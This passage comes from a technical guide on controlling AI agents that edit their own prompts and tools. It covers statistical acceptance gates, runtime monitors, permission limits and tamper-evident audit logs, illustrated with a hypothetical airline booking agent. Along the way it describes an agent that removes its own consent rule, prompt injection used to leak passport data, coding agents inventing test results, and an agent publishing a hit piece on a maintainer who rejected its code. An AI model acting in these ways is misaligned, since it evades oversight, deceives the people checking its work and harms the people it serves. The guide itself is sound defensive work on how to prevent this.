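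With bets of half the capital, eight wins in a row are enough to bring it to 20, as are ten wins and one loss. An error budget raises the target for each edit to 1 divided by the error rate permitted for that edit. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, the capital has to reach 40 for the first edit, 2,200 for the tenth and 202,000 for the hundredth, which takes 10, 19 and 31 wins in a row. A very good edit can therefore still pass late in the run, but a slight improvement will usually run out of tasks before it reaches the target.

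ZayxShawn compared this gate with the common rule of keeping any edit that raises the score. The agents were small Qwen2.5 models solving school mathematics problems, and both gates reused the same 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, the common rule kept 13 to 21 edits per run. On a separate set of 120 problems, 72% to 100% of these edits brought no improvement, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points overall. The betting gate kept fewer than one edit per run, and the agents' scores hardly changed. The common rule failed because it kept edits whose higher scores came from random variation. Current models are far stronger than these, but their results also vary from run to run.

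ZayxShawn's guarantee applies to each edit separately. In the worst case, 100 useless proposals would still lead to about five wrong acceptances.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, combines an anytime-valid test with an error budget for a run of unlimited length. The permitted error rate for test *k* is

δ ÷ [3.39 × *k* × (log(*k* + 1))²]

The constant 3.39 makes the allowances add up to exactly δ. Sengupta points out that with a more obvious choice, 2, the total would exceed δ by 69% without anyone noticing. With δ = 5%, the formula gives 3.1% for the first test, 0.026% for the tenth and 0.0007% for the hundredth. It is stricter than Wu and colleagues' formula at the tenth test and slightly less strict at the hundredth.

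In this design, the gate records a certificate for every decision, with the result and how much of the budget the decision used. If the evidence is too weak, the gate keeps the old version. Sengupta says that each statistical component has a published proof but the combination doesn't. There is also little practical evidence for the combination, because Sengupta left the gate for scaffold edits out of the live software-repair experiments, where it would have taken too long.

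### Limiting the share of bad edits

A budget that allows almost no wrong acceptances rejects many good edits. A developer might accept a few bad edits as long as most are good. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, present a gate called TRUST, which limits the share of bad edits among those it accepts. They call this share the false evolution rate:

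false evolution rate = expected value of (bad edits accepted ÷ all edits accepted)

If the gate accepts nothing, the share counts as zero. An edit is "bad" if it lowers the agent's true average score by at least a tolerance ε. In the main experiments, ε was 0.10 and the limit on the false evolution rate, *q*, was 0.30.

TRUST also uses betting, but it bets against the assumption that the edit loses 0.10 or more. This is easier to disprove than the assumption that the edit brings no improvement, so good edits need fewer trials. The error rate permitted for the edit in round *t* is

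α = ρ × *B* × (*R* + 1)

*B* is the remaining budget, which starts at *q*. ρ is the fraction of *B* that the gate uses in this round, and *R* is the number of edits accepted so far. α also has an upper limit.

If the run has 30 rounds and the gate divides the budget evenly, each round gets 0.30 ÷ 30 = 0.01. The first edit is allowed an error rate of 1%, so the capital has to reach 100. Once the gate has accepted nine edits, the next one is allowed 10%, so the capital has to reach only 10. The rule can be more lenient because a bad tenth edit would be only a tenth of the accepted edits.

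A language model can adjust ρ to give promising edits more of the budget. The guarantee holds even if the model favours the wrong edits, because the gate fixes ρ before the test and never uses more than *q* in total. Gao and colleagues switched the model off in only one setting, where the final score was 43.78%, compared with 44.91% with the model on. The difference is well within the uncertainty of the results.

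The experiments tested two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, on HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents), DROP (reading comprehension with calculations) and APPS (programming problems). Each combination of model and benchmark had five runs of 30 rounds, and the table shows averages over the six combinations. "Useless or harmful" is broader than the formal definition of a bad edit because it includes every accepted edit that brought no improvement. "Largest drawdown" is the biggest fall from an earlier score to a later one during a run.

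| Gate | Final gain, in points | Accepted edits that were useless or harmful | Good edits accepted | Largest drawdown, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any edit that raises the score | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 4.963 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.047 |

The Statistical Gödel Machine did badly here because, under its strict budget, it rarely had enough evidence to accept an edit. The version in the table accepted three edits across all 30 runs, and another version accepted none.

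TRUST's final gain was only about a point higher than that of the simplest gate, which did better in two of the six combinations. TRUST's main benefit was stability, since the agent's performance almost never dropped during a run. PACE was nearly as stable without any budget for the run. TRUST's 2.78% is also based on very few events, as the published averages and standard errors imply that only two of the 30 runs included a useless or harmful edit.

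### What the guarantees leave out

The formal guarantee for TRUST is much weaker than these results. It allows up to 30% of accepted edits, on average, to lower the score by 0.10 or more. It also does not limit edits that lower the score by less than 0.10, so five edits that each lower it by 0.08 would lower it by 0.40 in total while the false evolution rate stayed at zero.

This is bio-creep again, because TRUST compares each edit with the current version. That policy failed in Feng and colleagues' simulation of steady decline. Gao and colleagues include these small losses in their formula for the agent's final gain, but the formula doesn't limit their number. Their experiments showed little drift, probably because the agents proposed changes meant to raise the score. An airline that used TRUST would still need to compare new versions with the best approved one.

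A limit on the share of approvals that are bad is also easy to dilute. If the booking agent made 19 harmless rewordings and the gate accepted them all, the permitted error rate for its next edit would be 20 times the starting rate, unless the upper limit prevented it. In the version of their policy that limits a ratio, Feng and colleagues divide the number of bad approvals by the number of proven improvements, because a maker could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two equally good versions. The airline could likewise count only edits that significantly improve on the previous best.

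The false evolution rate also doesn't measure how much harm a bad edit does. An edit that lowers the average score by 0.10 counts the same as one that lowers it by 0.90. An edit that helps most customers but cancels the wrong booking for one in a thousand may count as an improvement. Wu and colleagues' guarantee has the same gap, and they note that it doesn't limit catastrophic losses. Both methods depend entirely on the score, so the airline would have to give a wrong cancellation a very low score or test for it separately.

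All of these guarantees also depend on assumptions about the test data. If the gate uses the same 50 tasks repeatedly and the agent learns from the results, its edits will start to suit those tasks better than they suit real customers. ZayxShawn doesn't prove that the guarantee still holds for the whole run when this happens. Gao and colleagues correct for it by assuming that reused tasks make a bad edit look at most 2 percentage points better than it is, but they can't determine the right figure from the data. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 23.33% of accepted edits were useless or harmful without the correction, 10% with it, and none when they tripled it.

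Wu and colleagues draw a fresh random sample from a large pool for each test. This makes the result valid for the pool, but not for cases outside it. Feng and colleagues used the soundest method, which is to test each new version only on data collected after it was proposed. An airline can do this more easily than a hospital because it gets new conversations every hour. If the agent writes a rule on Monday, the gate can test it on conversations with Tuesday's customers, which the agent can't have learned from. This delays the rule by a day.

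An edit can also change which tasks the agent receives. Suppose a new rule makes the agent ask so many questions about cancellations that customers phone the call centre instead. The remaining conversations are easier, so the success rate rises even though the agent has become worse at cancellations. Continuing to test on the old tasks avoids that error, but the mix of requests in the test no longer matches what the agent receives.

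Cai and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the change in the mix from the guaranteed gain. If 5% of conversations are replaced by different ones, the average score could fall by as much as 0.05, which would cancel a guaranteed gain of 0.03. Sengupta's gate also subtracts an amount based on how much the edit changes the distribution of scores, but this requires knowing in advance how sensitive the task mix is to edits. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, even the strict policy failed when the ranking of versions kept changing. Average sensitivity was 0.687, compared with 0.712 if the policy had never approved a new version. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a thorough review every couple of years and leave only the changes in between to an automatic policy.

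The airline's full review has the same purpose but happens much more often. If the airline starts a new 5% error budget after each monthly review, the 5% limit applies only within each month, and the chance of at least one wrong acceptance over a year could be as high as 46%. That may be tolerable if each review also compares the agent with the original and best baselines, because a harmful edit would then have to get past both the gate and the review.

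### Failures too rare to test for

If tests have too few trials to reveal a failure, no way of dividing the error budget will help. When an agent completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This bound comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*, the same equation that gives the 59 failure-free trials needed to confirm a rate below 5% in the earlier examples. The airline needs about 30,000 failure-free trials to show that an edit causes a wrong cancellation in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

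That number is for one edit, so at 144 proposals per run the airline would need 4.3 million conversations. An error budget raises the number further, because greater confidence takes more trials. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, the tenth edit would need about 77,000 clean trials and the hundredth about 122,000.

The trials also have to differ from one another. Running the same 50 tasks 600 times gives 30,000 conversations, but if none of those tasks involves a customer with two bookings on the same day, the trials can't reveal a failure that occurs only in that case. The verifier also has to be almost perfect. Wang and Qi's judge marked 21% of good conversations as failures. At that rate, it would raise about 6,300 false alarms in 30,000 trials, and a person would have to check each one before concluding that the trials contained no failures.

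In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing can't establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. In aviation, the usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

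Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as developers fix faults, but confirming the predictions would still take far too much testing. The second is to have several teams write the same program separately, so that a failure would require all the versions to go wrong at once. This works only if the versions fail independently, and no test can show that they do when failure rates are so low. An airline that relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes makes the same unproven assumption.

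DO-178C therefore relies on evidence of how developers wrote and checked their software rather than on a measured failure rate. A self-edit comes with little of this evidence, and running millions of test conversations is not a practical substitute. The airline can't wait for 30,000 error-free trials of the script that cancels duplicate bookings. Instead, a part of the system that the agent can't edit has to limit how many bookings the script can cancel each time a customer says yes.

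## Limits that hold whatever the agent writes

A cap on how many bookings a script can cancel doesn't depend on what the script contains, so the airline can verify the cap once and it will cover every script the agent writes later. A much more ambitious theoretical design lets a program change itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Aircraft makers instead leave the complicated part of a system unproved and put a small, thoroughly verified limit around it.

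### Self-change by proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. While it works on its task, it also searches for pairs of a replacement program and a proof. It switches to the replacement only if the proof ends with a statement of this form:

*u*(switch now) > *u*(keep searching)

Here *u* is the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life, after accounting for the computing it uses. The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the machine might find later, so a small improvement doesn't qualify if waiting would yield more reward. In a variant, Schmidhuber replaces > with ≥, and the machine then also accepts changes that provably do no harm, as in a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero and no sampling error.

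The machine's proofs start from axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its rewards and the ways its environment may respond. Engineers could write down the axioms for hardware and code. But the booking agent's environment consists of customers, so its axioms would have to include how often someone who writes "I might have to drop the trip" wants to cancel. The axioms can use probabilities, so uncertainty alone is no obstacle, but if the probabilities are wrong, the machine can correctly prove that a harmful edit is useful. Wu and colleagues, who replaced the proof with a statistical test, say the practical difficulty is getting such a model and proof for a complex learning system.

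The machine must also ignore improvements it can't prove. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will miss many provable ones. If it never finds a proof, it keeps running its original code.

### Why no checker works for every program

The airline cannot build a checker that reads any script and always decides correctly whether it would ever cancel a booking without consent. Suppose an engineer gave such a checker a script that runs a calculation and then cancels a booking without asking. The script cancels the booking only if the calculation finishes, so the checker would have to work out whether it ever does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all calculations. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties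 that all programs share or that none has.

The theorem still allows checkers that reject every script they can't decide about, though they will refuse some harmless ones. It also allows restricted languages, such as one that permits loops only over fixed lists, so that every script finishes. If a language has no command for cancelling a booking, we know without analysing the scripts that none of them can cancel one.

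Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, used a restricted language for tools that agents write. L3M is a harness from Amazon, written in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. An agent that keeps repeating the same steps can write them as a program, which becomes one of its tools the next time it starts. L3M first runs three checks:

- The file must be a single expression built from approved parts. L3M checks its form before compiling it, because compiling can itself run code.
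- The program must declare each kind of access it uses, such as reading files or fetching web pages. A program that fetches a page without declaring network access fails to compile.
- The declared access must be of a kind that L3M allows for such programs, and the agent must already have it.

Under these rules, however complicated the booking agent made its fare-lookup tool, the tool could still access only what the agent already could. Eisenach and colleagues prove only facts about individual checks, for instance that a program directly names only approved parts. They support with arguments and tests, but do not prove, the claim that the checks together confine a malicious program. They also assume that the Lean compiler and the operating system work correctly.

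### Partitions and fallbacks in aircraft

An aircraft computer may run a level A flight-control function beside a level D maintenance log. Partitioning gives each its own memory and processor time slots, so a fault in the log can't overwrite flight-control data or delay flight-control calculations. DO-178C then lets developers verify the log only to level D, but the partitioning software must meet the highest level of anything it separates. The airline can likewise separate everything the agent edits from the gate, the permissions and the booking service, and run those three under accounts the agent can't use.

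When the less trusted part has to control something important, as the booking agent does, isolation is not enough, so engineers use run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor watches a complicated controller. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists its parts as a high-performance controller, a monitor, a verified safe controller and a switch between the two controllers. In a drone, a neural network might choose the route while the monitor calculates whether the safe controller could still keep the drone inside its permitted area after the next command. If not, the safe controller takes over. Developers must verify the monitor, the safe controller and the switch thoroughly, but not the neural network. The standard practice ASTM F3269 sets out this approach for aircraft. According to *ADMITBench*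 (2026), a later version called Black-Box Simplex works even when nobody can inspect the controller's internals, which suits a language model.

Simplex began as a method of change control. Its designers presented it in 1998 as a way to upgrade control systems safely while they were running. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when the safety argument survives any replacement of the controller, even by one designed to defeat the monitor. Their limit on the probability of a safety violation is

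Γ + Σεₜ + η

Γ is the probability that the monitor is ever wrong about the current situation, εₜ is the chance that the check goes wrong at step *t*, and η is the risk left over from the original safety argument, including the fallback. The formula has no term for the controller, so a bad controller doesn't raise the limit, though it does make the system fall back more often.

The result holds only if every action passes through the check. It also fails if the check sometimes errs, because the controller can keep trying until an unsafe proposal gets through. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic check, which makes every εₜ zero. They also warn against waiving the check when the controller reports high confidence, since a faulty controller could always report high confidence.

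### Requiring recorded consent

The airline can build a deterministic check into its booking service:

1. The agent asks to cancel a booking.
2. The airline's website shows the customer a page with fixed wording that names the passenger, the flight and the fee.
3. If the customer presses "Cancel this flight", the website stores a consent record. The agent's account can't create or alter these records.
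4. The booking service cancels the flight only if a record exists for that booking and that customer, is less than 15 minutes old and is unused. It marks the record as used in the same step.

The last step checks four yes-or-no conditions on a record: whether it has the right booking, has the right customer, is recent and is unused. Only one of the 16 possible combinations permits the cancellation. Engineers can test all 16, which they could never do with every possible wording of a prompt.

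Every cancellation by the agent now requires its own consent record, whatever the prompt contains. The agent could delete "confirm before any cancellation", or add a rule that a customer who gives a reason for cancelling has confirmed. Either edit might annoy customers, but neither would let the agent cancel a flight unless the customer pressed the button. If the customer pressed it once, the script for duplicate bookings would cancel one booking and its other three requests would fail.

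Marking the record in the same step prevents two simultaneous requests from both using it. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes the same fault when two agents each follow the rules but spend at the same moment and together exceed a $100,000 budget. Spending and rate limits therefore need one shared counter.

The airline could instead have a model read the conversation and judge whether the customer agreed. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on any such check when two situations look alike but call for different decisions:

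α + β + δ ≥ 1

α is the chance of allowing the action when it is wrong, β is the chance of refusing it when it is right, and δ measures how well the evidence separates the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose a customer writes "I suppose I'll have to cancel", and δ is 0.3. If the airline wants to refuse at most 5% of customers who mean it, the check will wrongly allow at least 65% of the cancellations for those who don't. A better judge can't beat this limit with the same evidence, but the button supplies better evidence.

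Only some of the airline's rules can work this way.

| Rule | What the booking service can check |
|---|---|
| Cancel only with consent | The consent record |
| Change only the current customer's bookings | The customer's login |
| Make no refunds | The agent's account has no access to refunds |
| Cancel at most three bookings per conversation | A counter that the agent can't reset |
| Don't mislead customers into consenting | Only that the customer saw the fixed page and pressed the button |
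| Give fair advice | Nothing |

The rule "Give fair advice" can't be enforced regardless of what the agent writes, for two reasons. First, the harm is in the agent's words, so there may be no booking request for the service to block. Second, nobody has defined fairness precisely enough for a program to check it. Two experienced travel agents could disagree about recommending a cheap fare with a 40-minute connection. The airline can enforce a narrower rule, such as always showing the cheapest fare on its website beside the agent's suggestion, but it still depends on tests and judges for other aspects of fairness.

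### Permissions, allowances and fixed text

L3M extends the same approach to an agent's other abilities. A person decides what the agent may access, and the harness creates an access token for each permission. Tools that need a missing token don't appear in the agent's list. When an agent starts a helper, the helper's permissions can't exceed the agent's, and the agent must lend it part of its remaining allowance of model calls. Without the lending rule, an agent could get around a limit on model calls by starting more helpers. The proof for the allowance covers one round of lending, and Eisenach and colleagues haven't extended it to a whole run.

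The agent must also be unable to change the gate or its verifier, and Wu and colleagues require a separate justification for any change to them. *VERSE* (2026) describes a self-modifying optimiser whose verification tools have fixed internals. Code that the optimiser writes must pass a safety check and a test run before the optimiser loads it.

Locking part of the prompt gives a weaker guarantee than control code does. The airline could keep the sentence "Never discuss another passenger's booking" in a file that the agent can't edit, and have the control program insert it at every step. The model would then always receive the sentence, but might not obey it. The agent could also add an exception further down the prompt for families travelling together. Control code is more dependable because the computer runs it as written, so the airline should use code for any rule it can express that way.

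### What the limits cost

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much work an agent can still do under such limits by having Claude Opus 5 attempt 37 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench three times each. In the most restricted set-ups, it had no shell and could use only tools whose effects were reversible or limited in advance.

| Set-up | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with all permission checks off | 59.5% |
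| L3M with a shell | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |
| L3M without a shell or agent-written tools | 24.3% |

Removing the shell reduced the number of solved tasks by about a third. The gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell is probably due more to tuning, since nobody had yet optimised L3M's prompts or tools. Agent-written tools added only 2.7 points, or one task out of 37, so there is little evidence yet that they help. A booking agent would probably lose less than these agents did, because it has a few well-defined jobs and no need for a shell.

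In a separate comparison, a second model reviewed each shell command before it ran. This increased model calls by about 85% and added a median delay of 8.6 seconds per command, with no significant change in the success rate. The two models failed to agree on only 2.4% of the commands, which a person would have to decide.

### Cheaper proofs for code

Until recently, proving properties of ordinary software took too much expert work for most projects. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying the compiler CompCert took about 3 person-years, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In May 2026, Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* still described verified code as too expensive for most production software.

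That October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, writing them by hand would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because machine-written proofs about compiled code tend to be long, and because the seL4 team proved that the system does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger result than the absence of memory errors.

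The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that the programs don't crash on any input of up to 64 MB. A typical program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. A proof covers every input within its limits, unlike fuzz tests or the 30,000 conversations the airline would need to show that a failure is rare.

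The agent's script for duplicate bookings cancelled the wrong seat without crashing, so it could still pass such a proof. To rule out that error, the airline would have to specify what counts as a duplicate. If it chose "same name, same flight, same date", Claude might prove that the script cancels only duplicates, yet the script would still cancel the seat of a son travelling with a father of the same name. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions.

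The agent must not write its own specification either. Eisenach and colleagues point out that L3M won't compile if a change breaks one of its central theorems, but will compile if the change weakens the theorem itself. They recommend that someone other than the optimising agent hold the specification and the evaluation criteria.

Even at the new prices for proofs, the airline would get more from proving the consent check correct than from proving each script correct. One proof of the check covers the cancellations made by any script the agent ever writes, and the check changes far less often than the scripts do.

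### Harm inside the limits

An agent can still do damage with actions it is allowed to take. Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker who plants instructions in a web page or file may gain full control of the model. In that case, L3M limits the damage to what the agent's permissions allow but does not prevent it. The booking agent might quote the wrong baggage fee or persuade a customer to book a flight that arrives after the wedding.

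The agent might also achieve a forbidden result with a permitted tool. If the check covers only the "cancel" command, the agent could move a passenger to a flight on the wrong day or remove the passenger from a group booking. The booking service therefore has to check what each request would do, whatever the request is called. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that applies each request to a copy of the system's state and lets the real request through only if the result complies with the rules. The airline could require a consent record whenever a passenger would lose a seat. The method misses actions that bypass the monitor and changes that the copy doesn't represent.

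Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If the booking agent is allowed to read passport details and send emails, a hidden instruction in a forwarded itinerary could make it email those details to a stranger. L3M allows a person to give one agent both private data and open network access. Eisenach and colleagues suggest splitting such work between agents. For instance, when a customer uploads a doctor's letter to avoid a fee, a separate agent with no tools could read it and report whether it covers the travel dates, answering only "yes", "no" or "unclear". A hidden instruction in the letter could make that answer wrong, but it couldn't reach the booking agent.

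The limits also apply only to the actions they were written to cover. If the airline starts selling hotel rooms, the consent check for flights won't apply to hotel cancellations until someone extends it. This is partly why a tool that needs new access counts as a "new approval" edit. Access can also grow without an edit. If the agent may call any function of the outside seat-map service and the provider adds one that releases seats, the agent can then release seats. The airline should list the permitted functions individually, so that a new one stays unavailable until a person approves it.

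## Keeping an audit trail of self-edits

Even with enforced limits, some conversations will go wrong, and customers may complain months later, after the booking agent has changed its prompt dozens of times. The airline then needs an audit trail, a protected, time-ordered record of what changed, who or what changed it, on what evidence and with whose authority. An outsider should be able to use it, without help from the airline's engineers, to rebuild the exact agent that acted at a given moment and find who or what authorised each difference between that agent and the approved baseline.

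Suppose an investigator needs to know which version of an agent served a customer at 14:40 on 3 December. The investigator starts with the baseline, applies each later edit up to that minute, and compares the hash of the result with the hash stored with the conversation. The rebuilt agent may still answer differently, because answers vary from run to run and the provider may have withdrawn the model. But the investigator can examine the same prompt, tools and memory.

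To show which rules may have influenced a conversation, the audit trail has to include rejected edits as well as accepted ones, the times when the rejected edits were in force, and the rules that the agent read in each conversation. In the system that Tayebati and colleagues built, rules were in force during their trial, so even a rule that was later rejected could influence some conversations. The agents also didn't automatically see every accepted rule. They saw an index of rule files and had to open or search a file to read its contents.

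Developers need such records too. Ge and colleagues write that users told Anthropic its research agent was missing easy-to-find information. The team couldn't tell whether the cause was poor search queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools until it added tracing to the live system.

### What existing rules require

Under DO-178C, developers write two indexes. One identifies the configuration of the software, and the other identifies the environment that produced it, so that engineers can reproduce both. The FAA's 2018 order on software approval also calls for conformity inspections, in which people check that the product matches these records. Before a test that counts towards certification, an inspector verifies that:

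- the build and load files came from the controlled library
- the developers followed the approved instructions for building and loading the software
- the part numbers and integrity checks in the unit are correct.

Another inspection must accompany any FAA ground or flight test of the whole aircraft to show that the unit contains the right approved version. If an agent edits itself several times a day, the result of such an inspection would soon be out of date, so the airline has to rely on the hash check before each conversation and store the result of each check.

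The FDA has rules for the electronic records that companies must keep about products such as drugs. Section 11.10 of those rules, *Controls for closed systems* in the eCFR, requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of each time an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier information. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect and copy it. The company must also keep a trail of changes to the system's documentation.

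The audit trail has to record operators' actions "independently", so the people who change a record don't write its history. An agent that edits its own prompt is in the operator's position, so something other than the agent must write the history.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. For most systems, the Act doesn't specify which details to record. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it.

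Six months is too short for records of self-edits. A rule that the agent adds in January may first cause harm in September, when a company that keeps logs only for the minimum period has already deleted January's. The Act also requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after they put the system on the market. The documentation rule is a better model, because a self-edit changes the system itself. The airline should keep each edit's record for as long as any version containing the edit is in use, and then until customers can no longer bring claims.

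### One complete record

The table below shows a record for the narrower version of the cancellation rule. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry 212 |
|---|---|
| Parent version | Prompt revision 14, with its hash and the hash of the whole manifest |
| Text difference | Adds "Confirm before a cancellation unless the customer has already given a clear yes" |
| Trigger | Conversation 8812, in which the agent cancelled a trip while the customer was only thinking aloud |
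| Proposer | The booking agent, with the model's dated name; second attempt, after the rejection in entry 211 |
| Stated reason | "Customers sometimes mention cancelling before they decide" (the agent's words, unverified) |
| Test results | Original failure: 0.40 before, 0.71 after. Protected cases: none of 16 worse in two replays in a row. Refusals: 10 of 10. Links to all transcripts |
| Verifier version | The judge model's dated name and the hash of its instructions; strength 0.70; passed "delete the signal" on 30 November |
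| Decision | Accepted by gate version 9 as prompt revision 15 |
| Authority | Version 2 of the change control plan, with the name of the manager who signed it |
| Time | Proposed at 14:07 UTC on 3 December 2026; in force from 14:52 |
| Previous entry | The hash of entry 211 |

The customer who wrote at 14:40 was therefore talking to revision 14, although the agent had already proposed the rule that might have helped.

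Decision and authority are separate fields because the gate only applied the plan, and a person authorized it to do so. If the airline later discovers that its judge gave constant scores for a month, engineers can use the recorded verifier version to find and retest every edit that relied on the faulty judge.

### Linking the entries with hashes

Anyone who can edit an ordinary log can change an old entry without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes such changes visible by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

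*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁ followed by the text of entry *n*)

Here are three entries, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Previous hash | Content | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | 5e07 | "Confirm before any cancellation": rejected | 7c1e |
| 212 | 7c1e | Narrower rule: accepted | a94b |
| 213 | a94b | Script that cancels duplicates: needs a person's approval | 03d8 |

Suppose someone changes "rejected" to "accepted" in entry 211. The entry's hash is no longer 7c1e, so it doesn't match the hash stored in entry 212. If someone deletes entry 212 instead, entry 213 refers to a hash that no remaining entry has.

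The chain alone doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite all of it. That person could change entry 211 and recalculate every later hash, and the chain would still look valid. Removing entry 213 from the end also leaves a valid chain. The airline can expose both kinds of tampering by sending the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor, every hour. If the auditor holds 03d8 and the airline's log no longer contains it, somebody has altered the history.

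The log must be outside the agent's write access, because an agent that could write to it could recalculate the hash chain between two hourly messages. It could also leave an edit out, and hashes can't reveal an edit that was never recorded. The program that installs edits should therefore write the log entry first, and install nothing if the log is unavailable. If the live prompt's hash then doesn't match the latest accepted entry, something has changed the prompt without going through that program. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. The coding agents that Zhang and colleagues studied sometimes invented results for tests they had never run, so the test results in the log must come from the test system rather than the agent.

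Privacy law may require the airline to delete a conversation that contains a customer's personal data. The chain can therefore store only a hash of the conversation, calculated with some random text so that nobody can guess the contents, while the conversation itself stays in another database. Deleting the conversation leaves the chain intact, but later investigators lose that evidence.

### What published systems record

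Three of the self-editing systems described earlier keep records of their decisions, each with a different emphasis.

| | Tayebati and colleagues | Sengupta | Wang and Qi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted edit | The test case, the measure and the improvement that justified it | The decision, the measurements and the error budget spent | A recorded session that links the change to its evidence |
| Edit not accepted | The rule becomes "retired" | "Hold", "reject" or "no solution found" | "Reject", or "refuse" with the missing precondition |
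| Most useful for finding out | Why the agent kept a rule | How much of the error budget remains | What is waiting for a person, and why |

Wang and Qi's distinction between rejecting and refusing a change is worth copying. Their platform rejects a change when the evidence shows that it is worse, and refuses one when it can't safely decide without a person, either because nobody has measured the verifier's strength or because the old version is gone. If a log recorded both as "not installed", its readers wouldn't see that the airline needs to fix its verifier.

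Sengupta's certificates would let an auditor add up the error budget and check that the gate never exceeded it. But the live experiments didn't test this for scaffold edits.

Tayebati and colleagues store the record of accepted rules where the agent's tools can't reach it. Their system also keeps an audit journal in the workspace where the agent writes its rules. The journal is safe there only if the agent has no other way to change the files in that workspace, and an agent with a command line on the same machine might find one.

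### The Matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. As he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent then published a post attacking his character.

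The agent ran on OpenClaw, which keeps an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. The default version includes an invitation for the agent to update it. This agent's copy included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", which could have encouraged the attack, so people wanted to know who had written them. Shambaugh publicly asked whoever ran the agent for the file's history.

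The operator came forward anonymously, published the file and denied ordering or reading the post. But Shambaugh reports on The Shamblog that the operator didn't know when those two lines had appeared or changed. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so even knowing that the agent wrote the lines would not identify which model did.

Shambaugh had to infer from the style of the text whether the operator or the agent wrote it. Some lines contained mistakes that looked human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others read like AI writing. The evidence on the free-speech section is mixed. It misspells "amendment", which suggests a person wrote it, but it is one of the two passages whose origin the operator couldn't explain. The file also told the agent to inform the user of any change. Shambaugh counts this as evidence that the operator wrote most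 of the file, but it is weak evidence because the agent may have ignored the instruction.

He estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an AI. In the first case, he thought the file was probably a mixture of the operator's lines and the agent's own edits.

A log of every change to SOUL.md would have shown who wrote the two lines, provided it recorded the text difference, the time, the model in use and the account that saved the change, and the operator and the agent had separate accounts. The operator's messages would also have had to be logged, because the operator could have asked the agent to add a line about free speech. Those messages would also have shown whether the operator ordered the attack. Shambaugh had only the agent's public activity on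 GitHub, which showed that the agent published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. This pattern suggests automation but doesn't show whether the operator gave the agent private instructions.

Since the operator controlled the machine and was anonymous, even a detailed log could have been forged. Hashes sent to an outside party before the attack would have ruled out a history that the operator made up afterwards. No log could show whether the two lines caused the attack. Estimating that would require running the same agent many times with and without those lines.

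### When the stated reason isn't the cause

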